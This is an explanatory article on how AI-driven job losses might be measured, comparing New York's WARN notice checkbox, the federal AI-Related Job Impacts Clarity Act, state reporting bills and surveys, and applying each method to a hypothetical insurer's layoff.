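Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a human-resources software company, saw "real reputational risk" in blaming a layoff on AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). A chief executive may hope that investors will admire the company's use of AI, but workers, their union and local reporters also read layoff notices.

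The two statements also carry different legal risks. Clark and Foreman explain in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements* that someone with authority to bind the employer must sign and attest to a New York notice. An executive who tells investors that AI will make the company leaner is making a forecast, which can be wrong without being dishonest. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to leave the box blank unless it could show which work the software took over.

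Both statements can be true. A company that cuts jobs to pay for AI, as Atlassian said it did, could reasonably tell the state that automation had not contributed. So a company that leaves the box blank but talks about AI to investors may have exaggerated to the investors, hidden something from the state, or answered two different questions honestly.

### The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, proposed a much fuller count in November 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter. The department would have 180 days to write rules on which large private companies must also report. Each employer would give four numbers for its operations in the United States:

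- people it laid off, where the layoff was "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating their work
- people it hired, where the hiring was substantially due to its adopting AI
- positions occupied during the previous quarter that it decided not to fill, because AI had replaced or automated the work
- people it was retraining because of AI

Employers would have 30 days after the end of each quarter to report. Within 60 days of the quarter's end, the department would publish a summary and the underlying data on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' website and send the report to Congress. Every other quarter, it would also analyze the net effect on jobs.

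This would fix several faults in Challenger's count. It would cover completed layoffs instead of plans, leave out jobs abroad, and include some of the jobs that disappear when an employer doesn't replace people who leave. It would still miss positions a growing company never creates, such as the engineers Salesforce might otherwise have hired.

The bill also defines an AI layoff narrowly. Chegg's cuts would probably not qualify, because the company lost customers to AI rather than automating its employees' work. The narrow definition makes the number easier to interpret, but the bill doesn't define "substantially" and sets no penalty for employers that ignore the requirement or report inaccurately.

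The Senate referred the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Representatives Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate, introduced a House version in June 2026. Giella still described both as bills in early December. If Congress doesn't pass the measure before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

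### State action in 2026

California has gone further than Congress. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires employers to disclose more when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The law takes effect in July 2027, and the state will publish a quarterly summary of jobs displaced by technology. Many of the companies that cited AI in 2025 and 2026 are based in California, so its law should be a better test than New York's. But it doesn't change the state's size thresholds or penalties, so small layoffs will still go unreported. A Connecticut law that took effect in October also addresses AI in layoff notices.

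New York's legislature has approved a second method, the AI Labor Information Act, which passed the Senate by 38 votes to 22 and the Assembly by 105 to 35 (Whittaker, 2026, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*). The bill would require annual reports from publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 people, if they operate in the state. Employers would estimate how many people they had displaced, hired or decided not to replace "due in full or in part" to AI (New York State Senate, 2026, *An Act to amend the labor law*). They would also report changes in working hours. The text doesn't limit these estimates to jobs in New York, so a multinational might include its staff worldwide.

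Hochul had not signed the bill by early September, when lawmakers were urging her to act (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026). She has vetoed other major AI bills under pressure from business, according to the CHRO Association's *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*.

Michelle Hinchey, the bill's Senate sponsor, argued for the new count partly by citing figures that evidently come from Challenger. Whittaker reports that she wrote in the bill's justification that AI was responsible for almost 55,000 layoffs in 2025, nearly 5% of all layoffs nationally. Challenger's figures cover announced cuts, not all layoffs.

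Another New York proposal would add a statement about AI to each layoff notice and run a two-year pilot to evaluate compliance and data quality, according to LegiPlex (2026), a legislative tracking service. It is the only one of these proposals that includes a test of its own accuracy. The notice would also include an estimate of the percentage of positions affected, which a checkbox cannot provide.

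### Asking a sample of firms

A survey like the New York Fed's can include small firms that never file a layoff notice. A national version could also deliberately include the very large employers that a regional sample may miss.

Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and John Hickenlooper (D-Colorado) want to add questions about AI to federal surveys. Their AI Workforce PREPARE Act would also require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Warner also asked the Labor Department and the Census Bureau in 2026 to collect more data on AI and work. The Clarity Act would let the Labor Department collect the four numbers through an existing survey, so these approaches could be combined.

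Until 2013, the Bureau of Labor Statistics used unemployment claims to identify large layoffs, then asked the employers for the reason, with automation among the possible answers. The bureau could therefore find layoffs that employers hadn't announced.

### One layoff under six methods

Suppose a publicly traded insurer lays off 300 of the 800 people at its New York office. Software now processes the claims that 100 of the laid-off workers used to handle. Another 120 served a large client that has left. The insurer cuts the remaining 80 jobs to save money for AI projects, and colleagues take over the work. It also leaves 40 claims jobs empty because software can do them, and hires 10 engineers to run the software. Its press release mentions only the 300 cuts and its plan to become an "AI-first" company.

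If the insurer answers every question honestly, the methods would record:

| Method | Record |
|---|---|
| Challenger's tally | Probably 300 AI cuts |
| Ordinary WARN notice | 300 layoffs, no cause |
| New York's checkbox | 300 layoffs to which AI contributed |
| Clarity Act | 100 AI layoffs, 40 unfilled jobs, 10 hires |
| AI Labor Information Act | 100 to 180 people displaced, 40 unfilled jobs, 10 hires |
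| Survey like the New York Fed's | One firm that laid off workers because of AI |

The count under the AI Labor Information Act is a range because the 80 jobs cut to fund AI may or may not have been lost partly "due to" its use. The checkbox is accurate about what it records, but adding up the jobs on notices with ticked boxes would overstate the number of claims jobs lost to software by 200.

The insurer's task is unusually easy in this example because each job was cut for only one reason. If the insurer had installed the claims software only because the client left and money was short, the same 100 job cuts would have two causes. Managers might then report all 100 as "substantially due" to AI, or none. Under New York's "in part" wording, all 100 would still count, but so would cuts in which AI played only a minor role.

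### Cost, incentives and definitions

The Business Council of New York State, which represents more than 3,200 members, opposes the state's reporting bill. In *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, the council calls the annual report a severe administrative burden and warns that it could expose trade secrets. The council also expects federal law to override the state's rules soon.

The cost objection is stronger against New York's bill than against the Clarity Act. Besides the employment figures, New York would ask what each company uses AI for, how often, how people oversee it and how it handles sensitive data. Counting lost jobs requires none of that, and dropping those questions would make each company's report much shorter. As for trade secrets, the state would have to present the employment data in aggregate. Congress has not passed the federal law that the council expects.

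George Borrello, a Republican state senator, objected to the bill's fine of up to $500 a day and said the state could survey employers instead. The fine could reach $182,500 over a year, although a company would first have 90 days to fix the problem. A survey of a well-chosen sample would cost less than annual reports from every company with more than 50 employees, and might produce better answers.

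A fine for failing to report also does little to make reports accurate. A company could falsely report zeros, and the bill doesn't provide for audits. Publishing each company's answers would let outsiders compare them with what it told investors, but it would also give the company a reputational reason to be less candid, as New York's checkbox does. Confidential answers are probably more candid, but only the government could check them. The Clarity Act leans toward publication, since it would put the underlying data online and offers confidentiality procedures only to private companies.

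The hardest objection is that AI job cuts are difficult to define. The Business Council argues that employers can't separate AI from ordinary restructuring and market shifts. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a policy brief that reviewed six federal bills, also treats reliable attribution as an open question. Borrello asked whether using ChatGPT instead of hiring someone to make an advertisement would count. Under the bill's text, it would count if the company had decided not to replace a marketer who left, but not if nobody had held the job before.

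Clearer rules would settle cases like that one. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, urged senators in July 2026 to standardize definitions "so that we compare apples to apples". Employers could also answer narrower questions more confidently, such as which tasks software took over and how many people used to do them.

Governments could also stop asking employers why they cut jobs. At the same hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, proposed linking firms' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages. She also wanted employers to add occupations to the wage records they already file, according to Roll Call. Researchers could then see whether claims processors lost jobs faster at insurers that used AI than at insurers that didn't, including at companies that never announced a layoff. They would still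 have to account for the fact that companies choose whether to adopt AI, and the result would be an estimate for a group of firms that couldn't show whether AI caused any single layoff.
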